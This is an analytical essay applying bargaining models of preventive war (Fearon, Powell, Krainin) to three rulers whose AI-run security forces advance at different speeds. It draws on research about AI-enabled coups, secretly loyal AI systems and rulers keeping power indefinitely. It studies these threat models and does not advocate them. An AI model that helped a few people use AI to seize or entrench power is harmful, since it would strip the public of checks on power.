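# Preventive purges among rulers whose AI capabilities grow at different speeds

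## Co-rulers, purges and promises nobody can enforce

A purge is the forced removal of someone from power by dismissal, arrest, exile or killing. Dictators purge for many reasons, including disloyalty and incompetence. In a preventive purge, the target is merely getting stronger. His colleagues do not think he is a danger yet, but they expect him to become one, so they remove him while they still can.

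Political scientists have studied the same motive among states, where it leads to preventive war, and much of their work also applies to a small group ruling one country together. It is less clear what happens when those rulers hold power through AI systems and one ruler's systems improve faster than the others'. No known government works this way, so any claims about it are extrapolated from models of war between states and from what past dictatorships did, and they could be wrong.

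### Three rulers

Three rulers, A, B and C, hold supreme power together. Each is a co-ruler in the sense that he has his own security forces, which are run by AI and include armed drones, surveillance, guard robots and software that can break into other people's networks. The three divide revenue, appointments and ministries by agreement. Today each would have roughly an even chance in a fight with either of the others.

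Then A's systems start to pull ahead. Maybe A has more chips, or was the first to use AI to design the next AI. B and C work out that in a year or two A will probably be able to beat either of them, and perhaps both at once. That makes A the rising ruler and B and C the declining rulers, even though their own systems are improving too. A assures them that he is happy with his third, and he may well mean it.

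When there are only two rulers, removing one is just a fight between them. A third ruler matters because B and C have to combine to remove A, and once A is gone they have to live with each other.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives each of these people a little power over whoever is in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and so let very few people rule, in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the army or the state but are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the best AI capabilities in weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves. The paper also notes that seizing power need not take a large force, since past coups have succeeded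 with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in.

All of this assumes AI that beats top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this would take capabilities far beyond those of the day. They made no claim about how many people would try to seize power if they could.

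Davidson and colleagues mostly analyse seizures of power by one person or by a small group that acts as a unit. They don't analyse three rulers who have separate AI forces and are wary of each other. But they do write that after a coup, a leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. In an ordinary dictatorship, A tolerates B and C partly because he needs their police, their provinces and their followers. If A's AI systems can do all that work, he no longer has this reason to keep them. Power might also last much longer than it used to, since Davidson and colleagues think rulers could use AI to hold on to it indefinitely, though foreign states might be able to prevent this if the rulers control only one country. So B and C could lose more by being shut out than the losers of past power struggles did.

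They also make the more reassuring point that different actors can keep each other in check if everyone has access to the same capabilities. A, B and C are in roughly that position as long as their systems stay comparable, but A's progress threatens that comparability.

### Why fight at all?

The prospect of A becoming stronger gives B and C a reason to purge A, but A's forces will resist, the fight will wreck data centres and drones that all three would like to keep, and B and C might lose. To explain a purge, we therefore also need to explain why the three don't make a deal instead.

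In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states with rational leaders ever fight when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, and he put that question at the centre of the study of war. Whatever division they end up with, both would have done better to agree on it at the start.

In his example, two people can split $100 in any way they both accept, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight would. This bargaining range exists because fighting would cost them $40 in total.

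The same thing works for rulers, treating B and C for the moment as one side. Set the value of what they are dividing at 1. Let *p* be the chance that A wins a fight, and let *d* be the cost of conflict, meaning the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys. Then:

- fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A;
- fighting is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B and C;
- the two add up to 1 − *d*, so there is always a surplus of *d* to share out if nobody fights.

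Fearon's dollar example is the case where *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4. Now suppose A becomes much stronger and *p* rises to 0.9. Fighting is worth 0.54 to A and 0.06 to B and C together, so any deal that gives A between 0.54 and 0.94 is better for everyone than fighting. The terms are much worse for B and C than before, but a deal is still possible.

A shift in power does not by itself explain a purge. Fearon raised this objection to the usual argument for preventive war. The rising side does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, now and later. Someone who thinks B and C will purge A has to explain why those concessions would not be enough.

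The result needs a few assumptions that are slightly less plausible for rulers than for states. Two of them are that each side has some true chance of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently, and that neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon thought few state leaders had gambled compulsively with their own regimes, and offered Hitler as a possible exception. People who reached the top of a dictatorship by force may be more inclined to gamble, since they have already taken that kind of bet and won.

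The prize also has to be divisible. Supreme power looks harder to divide than money, and one of Fearon's examples is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. But he noted that the candidates could in principle have taken turns, and that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and avoid wars. A, B and C already share power, so if they turn on each other, the cause is probably not that power cannot be shared.

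### Two reasons deals fail

Fearon found two sound explanations. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is his example of how this goes wrong over relative strength. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how good its own untested army had become. It had no good way to tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia saw no need for real concessions, and Japan went to war. A ruler who hides or exaggerates what his AI systems can do would create the same kind of problem.

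The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a bargain would be better for everyone than fighting but fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. This can happen without any secrets, even if A, B and C agree completely about who is strong, how fast that is changing and what each wants. A may promise to keep to his third next year, but all three already know that he will be able to take half by then.

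Private information and the commitment problem need different remedies. Letting B's engineers inspect A's data centres would help with private information, but it would not ease the commitment problem, which is the main basis of the case for a preventive purge. Inspection could even make things worse if the engineers confirmed that A is about to pull ahead.

### How a ruling group resembles a set of states, and how it does not

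Inside a well-ordered state, people mostly keep their agreements and do not settle disputes with private armies, because otherwise a government can punish them. Scholars of international relations call the situation between states anarchy, meaning only that no authority can police their agreements.

The description also fits A, B and C, even though they live inside a state, because they control the courts and police that would punish a broken agreement. A judge who ruled against A would need B's or C's drones to enforce the ruling, which would mean B or C fighting A.

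History gives this comparison some support. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This suggests that the greatest threat to a dictator comes from inside his own regime. It does not show that preventive purges are common, because the estimate covers rulers whom others overthrew, not colleagues whom a ruling group expelled. It also does not separate rulers who were growing stronger from those who were failing.

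Anarchy alone also doesn't explain why B and C would attack A. Nothing stops them now, but nothing stopped them last year either, and they left him alone. Fearon raised the same objection to older theories of war, arguing that the lack of a world government explains why states can fight but not why they would choose something so costly. The lack of an enforcer, combined with A's growing lead, could give B and C a reason to attack.

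There are several ways in which rulers are unlike states, and they do not all point in the same direction.

**Losing is usually final.** Fearon imagines two gunslingers with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but prefers peace to a gunfight. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain a bargain by threatening to retaliate against cheating. That threat doesn't work for the gunslingers, because the one who is cheated may be dead and unable to retaliate.

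The political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev pointed out that existing models of war as a commitment problem did not explain how fighting could solve that problem unless it completely destroyed one side, which very rarely happens to states. Purges, however, often do eliminate a ruler. If A is dead or in prison, he will not be stronger next year. A purge can therefore solve B and C's problem more completely than most wars could, which seems like a reason to expect a stronger preventive motive among rulers than among states.

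There are also reasons not to purge. A knows what losing means too, so he should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid it. Purges can also later hurt the people who carry them out. Egorov and Sonin note that purging challengers raises the stakes if somebody later overthrows the regime.

**The rulers share institutions.** They have one treasury and one power grid, and very likely some of the same data centres and chip suppliers. Moving resources from A to B is much easier than redrawing a border, so there are more possible settlements. But sharing can also make a purge easy. B and C might cut the electricity to A's computers, cancel his access codes and arrest him in a building all three use. An easy purge means a small *d*, which leaves less surplus to bargain over. Which effect is bigger probably depends on who controls the electricity and the access codes.

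**They meet in person.** B can then ask A what he is planning, but this probably helps less than one would hope, because people can make threats and promises they don't mean. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. B has the same difficulty when A swears that he will never want more than a third, since A would swear this whether or not it was true.

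**Each ruler is one person.** Fearon's models treat a whole state as a single decision maker, which is a big simplification. A ruler whose machines obey him is much closer to that than any state is, so in this respect the models may fit rulers with AI better than they fit states.

Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking a two-player game for a description of a real dictatorship, which also consists of institutions, networks and social relations. They also cite work on regimes where several factions balance each other and none can defeat the rest, so struggles for power are not winner-take-all. A, B and C start out in such a balance. It is unclear how much of the warning would still apply if AI had replaced most of the people in those networks.

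### What would have to be true

The question, then, is whether B and C would remove A before his lead in AI grows too large, because nobody can hold him to a promise of restraint afterwards. For the answer to be yes, all of the following have to hold:

1. The expected shift in power is so large, compared with what a purge would destroy, that nothing A can credibly offer makes up for what B and C stand to lose.
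2. B and C act because of what A will be able to do later. If they think he is about to strike, they may still remove him, but that would be a preemptive purge.
3. A's lead in AI turns into a lead in force.
4. B and C can tell that this is happening while they are still strong enough to do something about it.
5. B and C can act together, and neither is too afraid of being next.
6. Nothing short of removing A would take away their reason for doing it.

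If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. The 80% is an illustration, since nobody has data to estimate it. The conditions are also surely not independent. For instance, a lead big enough to satisfy the third condition is probably also easier to notice.

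## Why a promise of future restraint fails when power is shifting

Nobody can make A keep to his third once he is strong enough to take more. But he could compensate B and C in advance by handing over his ministries and his whole share of the revenue while he is still weak, and he could promise to be generous in later years too. B and C have no reason to purge him if this is worth more to them than a fight, so the outcome depends on how much A can credibly offer.

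### The most A can offer

Fearon worked this out with a model of two states, which also fits the three rulers if B and C act as one side. Each year, A demands a share of a prize worth 1, and B and C either accept the rest or fight. Whoever wins a fight takes the whole prize every year from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ this year, then rises to *p*₂ next year and stays there. Both sides know both probabilities.

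The model also includes a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a ruler values next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A fight causes B and C a one-off loss, *c*, measured in years of the whole prize.

B and C can then compare fighting with waiting:

1. If they fight now, they get (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*.
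2. If they wait, A will demand *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ) next year. This is the most he can ask for before they would rather fight, so he has no reason to ask for less, then or in any later year.
3. The most A can give them this year is everything, which is worth 1.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ))/(1 − δ).

Fighting now is better for B and C if the first amount is larger than the last, which simplifies to:

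δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly how much power A is about to gain. The right side is what B and C lose by fighting, scaled down because the loss happens once while the prize recurs every year.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.4 this year and 0.7 next year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and B and C together lose the equivalent of one year's prize if they fight. If the prize is worth 1 a year, its discounted total is 10, and fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B and C. If they wait, fighting next year will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so A will demand 0.8 of the prize each year and leave them 0.2. Even if A gives them the whole prize this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so they fight now.

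All three would prefer a deal that gave B and C 55% of the prize every year. B and C's share would be worth 5.5, more than they get by fighting. A would keep 4.5, while a fight now is worth only 3 to him if it does him as much damage as it does them. But next year A will be able to insist on 80%, and promising not to insist doesn't take that ability away.

Paying in advance doesn't help much, because one year of the prize is small compared with all the years that follow. In this example a fight would have to cost B and C five whole years of the prize before they preferred to wait. (At that cost A would be taking everything in later years and could not ask for more, so the formula no longer applies and one has to compare the two amounts directly.)

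### Fear of the later peace

In Fearon's model, B and C fight now because they dislike the peace they would have to accept once A is strong. A never attacks after he becomes strong, because he can get what he wants without the losses of a fight. This differs from the usual explanation of preventive war, in which the declining side expects an attack later.

Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. Fearon reads the war as an attempt to prevent Iraq from gaining that leverage. Saddam Hussein's intentions hardly mattered to this calculation, because fewer competing sellers would have meant higher prices whatever he wanted.

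In the same way, A doesn't have to be planning anything against B and C. Next year he asks for the interior ministry, and they give it to him because a fight would be worse. The year after, he asks for a larger share of the chips. He may be friendly throughout, so reassurance about his character doesn't help.

More information about a rival's strength doesn't help either. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gave Britain in the 1930s as a case where learning more brought war closer. British leaders were at first very unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became increasingly sure that they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. Powell admitted that saying the two countries would have fought with no uncertainty at all is a judgement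 about a counterfactual. Hitler's aims also mattered at least as much as any shift in power, so the case is evidence that knowledge can lead to war, but only weak evidence about rising rivals.

The First World War is a closer fit. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon argued that they had reason to fear it even if Russia never attacked. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, which had its own restless Slav population, would have had to put up with it. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But nobody could have enforced the promise, and it was so obviously worthless that proposing it was pointless.

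Even so, the preventive motive probably didn't cause that war alone. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concluded that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but he cited Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. The same is probably true of co-rulers. B and C may tolerate A's growth for some time and then purge him during a quarrel about something else.

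### When the later outcome is a purge

States usually survive a bad peace, but a co-ruler who has given up his police and revenue may not. If A would purge B and C next year rather than take a larger share, the calculation changes in two ways.

First, waiting is worth less. In the example above, its value to B and C falls from 2.8 to at most 1, the value of one good year. Fighting now is still worth 5, so they have an even stronger reason to act.

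The other change depends on how likely B and C think a later purge is. Death or prison is a loss on top of losing a share of the prize, and they face it with probability 0.4 if they fight this year. If they wait, they face it next year with probability *q*, which they discount to 0.9*q*. So the fear of death or prison pushes them towards fighting only if 0.9*q* is more than 0.4, which requires *q* to be above about 44%. If they think *q* is lower because A will probably let them retire, the same fear is a reason not to fight him.

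This extension of Fearon's model makes A's intentions matter again. B and C need to know whether he would demand more from them or get rid of them, and he has a strong incentive to say he would only demand more.

A's reason for a purge is less obvious, since he could get nearly everything he wants by asking for it. One possible reason, described by Powell, is that deterring a rival costs money every year, and eliminating the rival frees that money for other uses. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that the country might then have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

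In Powell's model of this problem, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if a fight would destroy a smaller fraction of the prize than they devote each year to guarding against each other. For example, if A, B and C put 15% of everything into watching one another and a fight would destroy 10%, peace uses up more than war. This argument doesn't require power to be shifting, so it could give A a motive to purge B and C long after he has pulled ahead.

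AI might weaken this motive, even though it also makes B and C easier to replace. If guarding against them took very few resources, A would free up little by removing them.

### A more general condition

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) compared models of coups, civil wars, party politics and preventive war, and found that this same problem caused bargaining to break down in all of them.

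Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups is the closest to the case of a ruling group. A poor majority governs, and a rich elite can overthrow it, but a coup is worthwhile only during an economic crisis. In a crisis, the poor want to buy the rich off with low taxes. They can't cut taxes below zero, so one year of low taxes isn't enough and they have to promise several. But the crisis will probably be over next year, and once the threat of a coup is gone, the poor will want to raise taxes again. The rich know this, so they launch the coup during the crisis.

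A model of civil war that Powell took from Fearon's later work has the same structure. Rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak, because it will have no reason to keep its promises once it recovers. This suggests a ruler could be in danger without making any progress. If a fault shut down half of A's data centres for a month, B and C might purge him because he would soon regain his usual strength.

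Powell put what these cases have in common into one condition. It uses the following symbols:

- *t* is this year and *t* + 1 is next year.
- M₁(*t*) is the payoff that A can guarantee himself from year *t* onwards, whatever the others do. Here it is what he expects to get by fighting.
- M₂(*t*) is the same thing for B and C.
- *B* is the value today of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. It has nothing to do with the ruler called B.
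- δ is the discount factor, as before.

To keep the peace, A has to give B and C at least M₂(*t*), since they can get that by fighting. This year he can give them at most 1. From next year he can guarantee himself M₁(*t* + 1), so nobody will believe a promise to live on less than that. The most he can credibly promise for the future is whatever remains, *B* − M₁(*t* + 1), which is worth δ times as much today. B and C therefore fight if:

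M₂(*t*) > 1 + δ[*B* − M₁(*t* + 1)]

Everything there is to divide consists of this year's prize and the discounted value of all later ones, so *B* = 1 + δ*B*. Using this, the condition becomes M₂(*t*) + δM₁(*t* + 1) > *B*. In other words, what B and C can seize now and what A can seize later add up to more than there is, and no division can satisfy both claims. Subtracting M₁(*t*) from both sides gives the form in which Powell stated it:

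δM₁(*t* + 1) − M₁(*t*) > *B* − [M₁(*t*) + M₂(*t*)]

The shift in power is how much A's guaranteed payoff grows in a year. The surplus is what the rulers save by not fighting. Conflict follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

This can't happen if power isn't shifting, because the left side is then zero or negative and the surplus is never negative. That may be why B and C left A alone last year. It also means fast AI progress doesn't create the problem if all the rulers progress equally fast.

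Powell cautioned that such a condition takes the shift in power as given, without explaining where it comes from, and applies to a real case only if the model describes that case well. He thought the direct evidence was strongest for political parties in office that expect to lose it, which lock in their policies with cumbersome procedures that the other side will find hard to undo. Rulers also have a way out if they can bargain over the shift itself. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) found that shifts never lead to war in his model when both sides can negotiate over what makes them powerful.

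### How large a shift is enough

To get numbers out of the condition, let *p* be A's chance of winning a fight today and *p* + Δ his chance next year, so that Δ is the power shift. Let *d* again be the fraction of the prize that a fight destroys. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) to B and C. Putting these into Powell's condition gives:

δ(*p* + Δ) − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*)

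If the rulers are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, this reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. The left side is what B and C gain by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the fight destroys.

The table gives the smallest shift that makes conflict certain in this model, first for very patient rulers and then for rulers with a discount factor of 0.9 when A starts with a 40% chance of winning.

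| Fraction a fight destroys (*d*) | Smallest Δ, very patient rulers | Smallest Δ, δ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because A's chance of winning starts at 0.4 and can rise by at most 0.6. For rulers in the right-hand column, no shift is large enough to cause a fight if fighting would destroy more than a third of the prize.

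So the cheaper a purge is, the smaller the shift that can provoke it. If the only way to remove A is a battle between drone armies in the capital, B and C may put up with a lot. If they can cancel his access codes and arrest him at breakfast, a purge might destroy only 2% of the prize, and very patient rulers would then act on a shift of just over two percentage points. (A cheap purge may also reward whoever moves first, which is a separate danger.)

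Real purges vary enormously in how much damage they do, and it is hard to guess how much a purge among rulers with AI would do. If A's machines obey only him, they might fight on after B and C arrest him, which would make *d* large, or they might stop working, which would make it small.

The kind of damage a fight does also matters. In Fearon's version, the loss happens once. Powell pointed out that a one-time loss becomes negligible for very patient players, who care mostly about the endless stream of later prizes, so he assumed that fighting destroys a fraction of every year's prize. Wrecked data centres look more like a one-time loss, since the winner can rebuild them, while a province that breaks away during the fighting is lost permanently. If most of the damage from a purge can be repaired, *d* is smaller than it first appears.

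Fighting might also become less destructive as A's systems improve. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of the prize today, but next year A could remove B and C without destroying any of it. For very patient rulers with *p* at 0.4, the smallest shift that leads to conflict then falls from 0.25 to 0.12. B and C therefore have to worry about how destructive A's future fights would be, as well as his chance of winning them.

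These numbers also assume that A can hand over the whole prize this year. He probably can't, because he needs some chips, electricity and guards to stay alive. This doesn't matter much. If B and C can receive at most 80% of this year's prize, the 0.17 in the table falls to 0.14.

### Who benefits from not fighting

A much more important assumption is how the rulers will bargain once A is strong. Powell's condition describes the best case for B and C, in which A takes only what he could have won by fighting from next year on, and they keep everything saved by not fighting. If that isn't enough for them, no other outcome of the bargaining would be. Fearon's model describes the opposite case, in which A makes take-it-or-leave-it demands and keeps all the savings himself.

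If Fearon's way of bargaining is combined with Powell's cost of fighting, a much smaller shift in power leads to a purge. With *d* at 0.1, *p* at 0.4 and δ at 0.9, the smallest such shift is about 0.06, compared with 0.17 in the table. This threshold falls towards zero as the rulers become more patient, so almost any growth in A's power would be enough. Powell found something similar in a model where two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. If the state that wants more also makes the offers, a sudden jump of any size in its power can lead to war, but if the other state makes them, the jump has to be larger than *d*/(1 − *d*).

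Between 0.06 and 0.17, whether B and C purge A depends on how hard they expect him to bargain. They might restrain his demands by threatening to purge him later, but Fearon noted that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position wouldn't collapse, and he thought a preventive war would then be unnecessary.

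Whether a threat to fight next year would make waiting worthwhile for B and C depends on the numbers. In the first example, that fight would be worth 6 to A, so no threat could hold him below 60% of the prize. B and C would get 40% a year, which would raise the value of waiting from 2.8 to 4.6, still less than the 5 they get by fighting now. The threat also isn't very believable. If A asked for 70%, B and C would get 3 by accepting and 2 by fighting, so he would expect them to accept.

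Rulers who deal with each other every week might do better than this, since they can develop habits and expectations about what is fair. But those habits formed when the three were equally strong, and it is hard to say how long they would last. If B and C expect them to end soon, the thresholds in the table are too high.

### Slow shifts

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.8, a fight destroys 10% of the prize, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. B and C will fight A if δ(*p* + Δ) − *p* is more than 0.11, where *p* is A's current chance of winning and Δ is how much it will rise over the next year. If the whole shift happens in one year, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32, so they fight. If the shift takes eight years, at five points a year, the left side is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.005 in the first year and falls every year after that, so they do not fight.

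This is why the usual lesson from Powell's work is that shifts in power have to be large and rapid to cause war. When A grows slowly, B and C lose little by waiting one more year, and A can compensate them out of what all three save by not fighting. He never has to make one enormous promise that everyone knows he will break. Powell had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars this way, though he also said it was extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model.

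The political scientist Colin Krainin later found that slow shifts can cause war as well, if they go on for long enough. B and C don't have to compare fighting now with their position next year. They can compare it with their position in four years, or in ten. If they wait *k* years, they can receive at most the whole prize in each of those years, and after that everything except what A can by then take by force. The same algebra as before shows that peace cannot last if:

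δᵏ*p*ₖ − *p*₀ > *d*/(1 − *d*)

Here *p*₀ is A's chance of winning today and *p*ₖ is his chance after *k* years. When *k* = 1, this is Powell's condition.

Now suppose A's rise from 0.4 to 0.8 takes four years, at 0.1 a year. The value never exceeds 0.05 in any single year, so the one-year test does not predict a fight. Over the full four years, however, the value is 0.9⁴ × 0.8 − 0.4, or about 0.125, which is more than 0.11. B and C might accept A's money for a while, but no series of payments can prevent a fight for all four years.

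The eight-year version also passes the longer test. The value never rises above 0.005, however far ahead B and C look, because they discount A's strength faster than it grows. With these numbers, the threshold is a little over four years. If A gets from 0.4 to 0.8 faster than that, peace fails. If he takes longer, he can buy B and C off along the way.

That line depends heavily on how patient the rulers are. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 moves it from about four years to about 45. Patience has the opposite effect when power is stable, because people who care about the future have more to lose from a breakdown and so can often cooperate. When power is shifting, patient rulers also care more about the years in which they will be weak.

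Most dictators have good reasons to be impatient. They could die or lose power at any time, and a ruler who doubts he will be around in ten years has little reason to worry about how strong A will be by then. AI could change this if rulers came to think, as Davidson and colleagues suggest they might, that they could hold power indefinitely. Their discount factors would rise, and a slowly growing lead that earlier dictators would have ignored could become a reason for a purge.

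A discount factor of 0.99 matters only if B and C believe a forecast that runs for decades, and nobody can forecast AI that far ahead. They might reasonably hope to catch up with A in a few years, but in this model that hope helps them only if A can't use his lead to remove them first, even if he is far ahead for only a year.

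## How a preventive purge differs from a preemptive one

In every example so far, it has made no difference who moves first. B and C fight A this year rather than next because A's systems are improving, and they could spend a month planning without losing much. Real purges usually depend on surprise. If B's software could shut down A's drones before they left the ground, B might want to use it tonight, even if A's systems would never improve again.

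A purge is preventive if B carries it out because of what A will be able to do in a year or two. It is preemptive if B carries it out because he thinks A is about to strike, or because whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Levy made the same distinction for states in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), calling Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s preventive and its 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields preemptive. Either motive can lead to a single raid or a full war, so the scale of an operation does not show which kind it is.

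Levy wrote in *Preventive War* (2011) that preemptors don't want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one now because they expect a worse one later.

### When neither side can afford to wait

Suppose C stays out of it, so that only A and B can fight. They are then in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, each of whom is tempted to shoot first. Fearon turned this into a condition for when no peaceful division can last. It uses the following symbols:

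- *x* is A's share of the prize, which leaves 1 − *x* for B.
- *p*f is A's chance of winning if he strikes first.
- *p*s is A's chance of winning if B strikes first.
- *c*A and *c*B are what a fight costs each of them, as fractions of the prize.

A will leave B alone only if *x* is at least *p*f − *c*A. B will leave A alone only if 1 − *x* is at least 1 − *p*s − *c*B, so *x* can't be more than *p*s + *c*B. No division satisfies both of them if:

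*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B

Suppose A wins 60% of the time if he strikes first and 40% of the time if B does, and each loses 5% of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55% of the prize to leave the other alone. Both would prefer an even split to a fight, since they can't both go first. But each would do even better by accepting the split and then attacking, so neither can trust the other to keep to it.

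Not every advantage of attacking rules out a deal. Fearon found that if striking first reduces the attacker's losses without improving his odds of winning, the range of possible deals narrows but never disappears. New weapons might also make a stalemate less likely and total victory or total defeat more likely. This can make fighting less attractive to both sides, because rulers who mostly want to survive will avoid a gamble that could destroy them. So B's ability to arrest A quietly and by surprise rules out every deal only if the surprise also makes B more likely to win.

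The condition also does not easily explain why a purge happens when it does. If A and B had always had such a large first-strike advantage, one of them would have used it years ago. Fearon made this point about July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first but had lived at peace with the same military technology. A preemptive purge therefore requires a change, such as a new way of disabling a rival's machines.

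A smaller first-strike advantage can still make other disputes harder to settle. Suppose A and B would each lose the equivalent of 15% of the prize by fighting, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If surprise doesn't help, any division that gives A between 35% and 65% is stable. If surprise raises the attacker's chance to 60%, A has to get between 45% and 55%. A quarrel over a ministry, or a mistake about how strong A is, can more easily push the division outside this narrower range. Fearon thought this was the more plausible way for first-strike advantages to cause wars.

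### Waiting as a loss of power

Powell wrote the same condition in terms of a first-strike advantage, *f*. A wins with probability *p* + *f* if he attacks and *p* − *f* if B attacks. A fight again destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. To leave each other alone, A needs a share of at least (*p* + *f*)(1 − *d*) and B needs at least (1 − *p* + *f*)(1 − *d*). These add up to more than the whole prize if:

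2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*

This is the same as the condition for a preventive purge by very patient rulers, Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, except that 2*f* replaces Δ, the growth in A's chance of winning. Powell argued that the conditions are so similar because a first-strike advantage is itself a shift in power. If B attacks today, A's chance of winning is *p* − *f*. If B waits, A can attack instead, and his chance is then *p* + *f*. Waiting therefore lets A's chance rise by 2*f*, even though nobody has built anything.

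With a discount factor δ, Powell's general condition from the previous section becomes:

[(1 + δ)*f* − (1 − δ)*p*](1 − *d*) > *d*

When δ is close to 1, this reduces to 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If a fight destroys 10% of the prize, an *f* of just under 0.06 is enough, which means striking first raises a ruler's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, accept that the two problems have the same structure and describe the first-strike shift as essentially instantaneous. But they argue that a large, rapid shift is not enough to cause a war. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and in each battle one side may collapse. The two sides share this risk if both fight, but if only one fights, the other bears all of it. A surprise attack therefore gives the attacker a big advantage in one battle, but a victim who survives can fight back in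 the next.

The victim could deter the attack by threatening to fight for a long time afterwards, but the attacker doesn't believe the threat because both sides would rather make peace after the first battle than go on losing resources. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that peace fails when neither side can credibly threaten enough damage to make a surprise attack unprofitable.

This is probably less reassuring for rulers than for states. States usually survive the first battle of a war, but if B arrests A in the first hour, the fight may be over unless A's machines keep fighting without him. If B expected them to, he would gain much less by arresting A.

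### How much of the distinction survives

The same calculation can lead to either kind of purge, as Powell's argument shows, but the two situations still differ. A's growth gives B a deadline, because in a year B will have lost his chance to win. A first-strike advantage alone doesn't create a deadline. B risks an attack by A each night he waits, but if A does nothing, B can still strike the next day from the same position.

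Impatience also matters less when the shift is fast. A dictator who expects to be dead in five years may not care how strong A will be by then, but he still cares about being arrested tomorrow. A ruler who discounts next year by 10% tolerates more growth in A's power than a very patient ruler would. But he discounts tomorrow by only about 0.03%, so he responds to the risk of being surprised much as a very patient ruler would.

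Levy thought that either motive can affect one side or both. He was disagreeing with the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder, who had held that a preemptive motive affects both sides and a preventive motive affects only the one in decline. The stronger side in a crisis sometimes has reason to let the other strike first, as Israel did in 1973. Two sides can also each believe that they are falling behind, as before the Franco-Prussian War, when France feared the rise of Prussia and Prussia worried about French army reforms. A and B could make the same mistake if A is watching B's chips and B is watching A's software.

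The warning signs also differ. To detect a danger that might prompt a preventive purge, B would look at A's chip purchases and how quickly A's systems are improving, and he could watch these for months. Signs of an imminent strike include guards changing their routines or access codes suddenly failing, and B might have only a few hours to interpret them.

Measures that make one kind of purge less likely can make the other more likely. If A spreads his computers over ten hidden sites, B gains less from a surprise attack, so *f* falls. But A will also be harder to remove next year, which gives B more reason to act before the sites are ready. If A instead gives B a switch that can cut the power to A's data centres, B has less to fear from A's growth. But B can also start a purge by using the switch.

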